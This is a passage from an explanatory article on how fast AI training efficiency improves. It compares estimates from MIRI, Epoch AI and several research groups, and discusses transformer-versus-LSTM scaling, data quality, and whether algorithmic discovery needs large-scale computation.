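*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, used a simpler method. For each of several levels of test scores, it measured how quickly the minimum training computation needed had fallen. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one reader argued that this showed the method was unreliable. The reader also blamed two models that had used a lot of computation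 for their ability, but removing them lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. MIRI expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Catching up with a capable model can be much easier than producing the first one. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation, and the computation used for the large model usually isn't counted. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training computation. The post also shows that estimating yearly progress from models released close together can be badly misleading. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with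 about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain happened every month, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The next table converts the estimates into shares. It assumes that training computation grows fivefold a year and again counts each doubling equally:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Share from algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
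| 2024 estimate for language models | 3 | 1.5–64 | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 53% |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's post | 10 | 2–50 | 59% |
| MIRI's expectation | 20 | 2–200 | 65% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether algorithms or computation contributed more. Even the range of 2 to 50 in Epoch AI's post allows any share from 30% to 71%.

### Better algorithms or better data

These estimates don't separate better algorithms from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two by training small language models with methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of computation, they found that better text gave a 12-fold gain and better methods a 3.7-fold gain.

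The 2019 text collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on much more of the web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a language model. Using the newest methods and text together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The balance might be different for large models. Patel and Han think that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it can hold so little, while a large one can also learn from worse text. They also suspect that the new methods mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. Big networks can fail during training when their gradients become enormous or vanish, and a method that prevents this may not help a small run. If better data does matter less for larger models, that would fit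 Sutton's lesson, because selecting pages adds human judgment.

Choosing better web pages is useful, but it doesn't improve the learning algorithm. The methods that Patel and Han compared all used backpropagation with some form of gradient descent, and differed mostly in network design and training settings. These figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a new learning algorithm would help.

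### An advantage that grows with computation

Another problem with all the yearly estimates is that the value of an idea can depend on how much computation people use with it. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent network once widely used for language. An LSTM uses small calculations called gates to determine which parts of its running summary of the input to keep.

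They trained both designs on the same web text at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They measured each network's loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Because text is partly unpredictable, no network can reduce the loss to zero, so they subtracted an estimated minimum of 1.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which is a better result. The estimated difference was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation people used in 2017.

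The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. With C as the computation in FLOP, these formulas describe the results closely:

transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

Ten times as much computation cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. Because extra computation reduces the loss so slowly, even this small difference means the LSTM needs much more computation to match the transformer. According to the formulas, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation makes the transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger.

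Most of the other improvements they tested didn't grow in this way. Changes such as a different form of gradient descent, or a different way of representing word order, were usually worth less than a factor of two each. The main exception was a better way to divide computation between network size and amount of text. Under advice published in 2020, a company with ten times as much computation would make its network 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. This makes a big difference for the largest models, though nobody knows how many companies had followed the old advice.

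Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the scale of computation used in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. They estimate that at this scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the better division of computation a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold. The first two account for 88% of it if each doubling counts equally.

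The total is very uncertain. The experiments were tiny compared with a real training run, and Epoch AI criticises the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Better settings might also help the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale up. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grew within the tested range is much stronger than the evidence for any 2023 figure.

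### Why the shares depend on the order

If an idea becomes more valuable as computation grows, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. In this invented example, a transformer does as well as an LSTM with 8 times its computation in a small run, and as well as one with 80 times its computation in a run 1,000 times larger. A laboratory that moves from a small LSTM to a large transformer makes the same total progress, equal to 80,000 times more computation for the LSTM, whichever change it makes first:

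| First change | Credit to the transformer | Credit to computation | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | 8 | 10,000 | 18% |
| Computation | 80 | 1,000 | 39% |

The shares again give each doubling equal weight. Neither order is more correct. The laboratory gets the extra factor of ten only because it has both the better design and the additional computation.

The choice of comparison can even make algorithms seem to improve when they haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that differ only in the amount of computation used to train them. All of them have the same mixture-of-experts design as DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers estimate doubles efficiency at every scale. The series seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain when compared with an ordinary transformer.

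Whether algorithms or faster chips contributed more over the same decade may therefore depend on the scale of the experiment. Gundlach's group estimates that at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the scale of a student's experiment, better algorithms may have contributed only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement from chips that double in speed every two years. The factor from algorithms may have been in the thousands for the largest models.

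The yearly estimates are hard to correct for this. Ho and colleagues assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and said they had too little data to test the assumption in detail.

### Does research need more computation too?

If the largest gains from new algorithms appear only in large runs, researchers may need a lot of computation to discover them. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest gains have usually been of this kind. His team at the University of Chicago reviewed past improvements and tested several on a language model with 165 million weights. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while the transformer gave 10x to 50x at large scale. He estimates that perhaps 99% of the total historical gain came from ideas that need a lot of computation to show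 their value.

One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting a transformer's attention heads share keys and values. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a serious problem, so the benefit wasn't obvious. The technique became important as models grew. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

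The transformer is a weaker example than Josephson suggests. In Gundlach's experiments, a modern transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP. A Rubin GPU at peak speed could finish such a run in a quarter of a second. A small trial would have shown that the transformer was better, though it would have greatly underestimated the eventual advantage.

The same trial, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, would have taken about three years on a 1990s research workstation but only 17 minutes on a 2013 GPU. Lack of computation could easily have kept people from recognising the transformer in 1995, but it explains much less convincingly why nobody had introduced it by 2015.

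Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, thinks researchers can often predict large results from smaller experiments. He points out that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs happen at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many ideas that depend on scale, and far more than most independent researchers can afford.

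DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to both of them. Its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek made important improvements with much less computation than its largest rivals had. But the most valuable of these improvements worked best at large scale, and the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used are a lot of hardware for anyone outside a large company.

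Progress from better data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training computation, and considers better data a more likely explanation than ideas that depend on scale. Patel and Han say the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could find many such improvements by repeatedly training models on different text and comparing them.

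None of this directly measures how much faster a research group would make discoveries with more computation. A better test would give similar groups different amounts of computation and compare the ideas they found, but judging the result would take years if some ideas proved useful only in much larger runs.

However large the effect is, a laboratory can test each idea at several sizes and compare the rates of improvement, because runs using 1, 10 and 100 units of computation together need only 11% more than the largest run alone.
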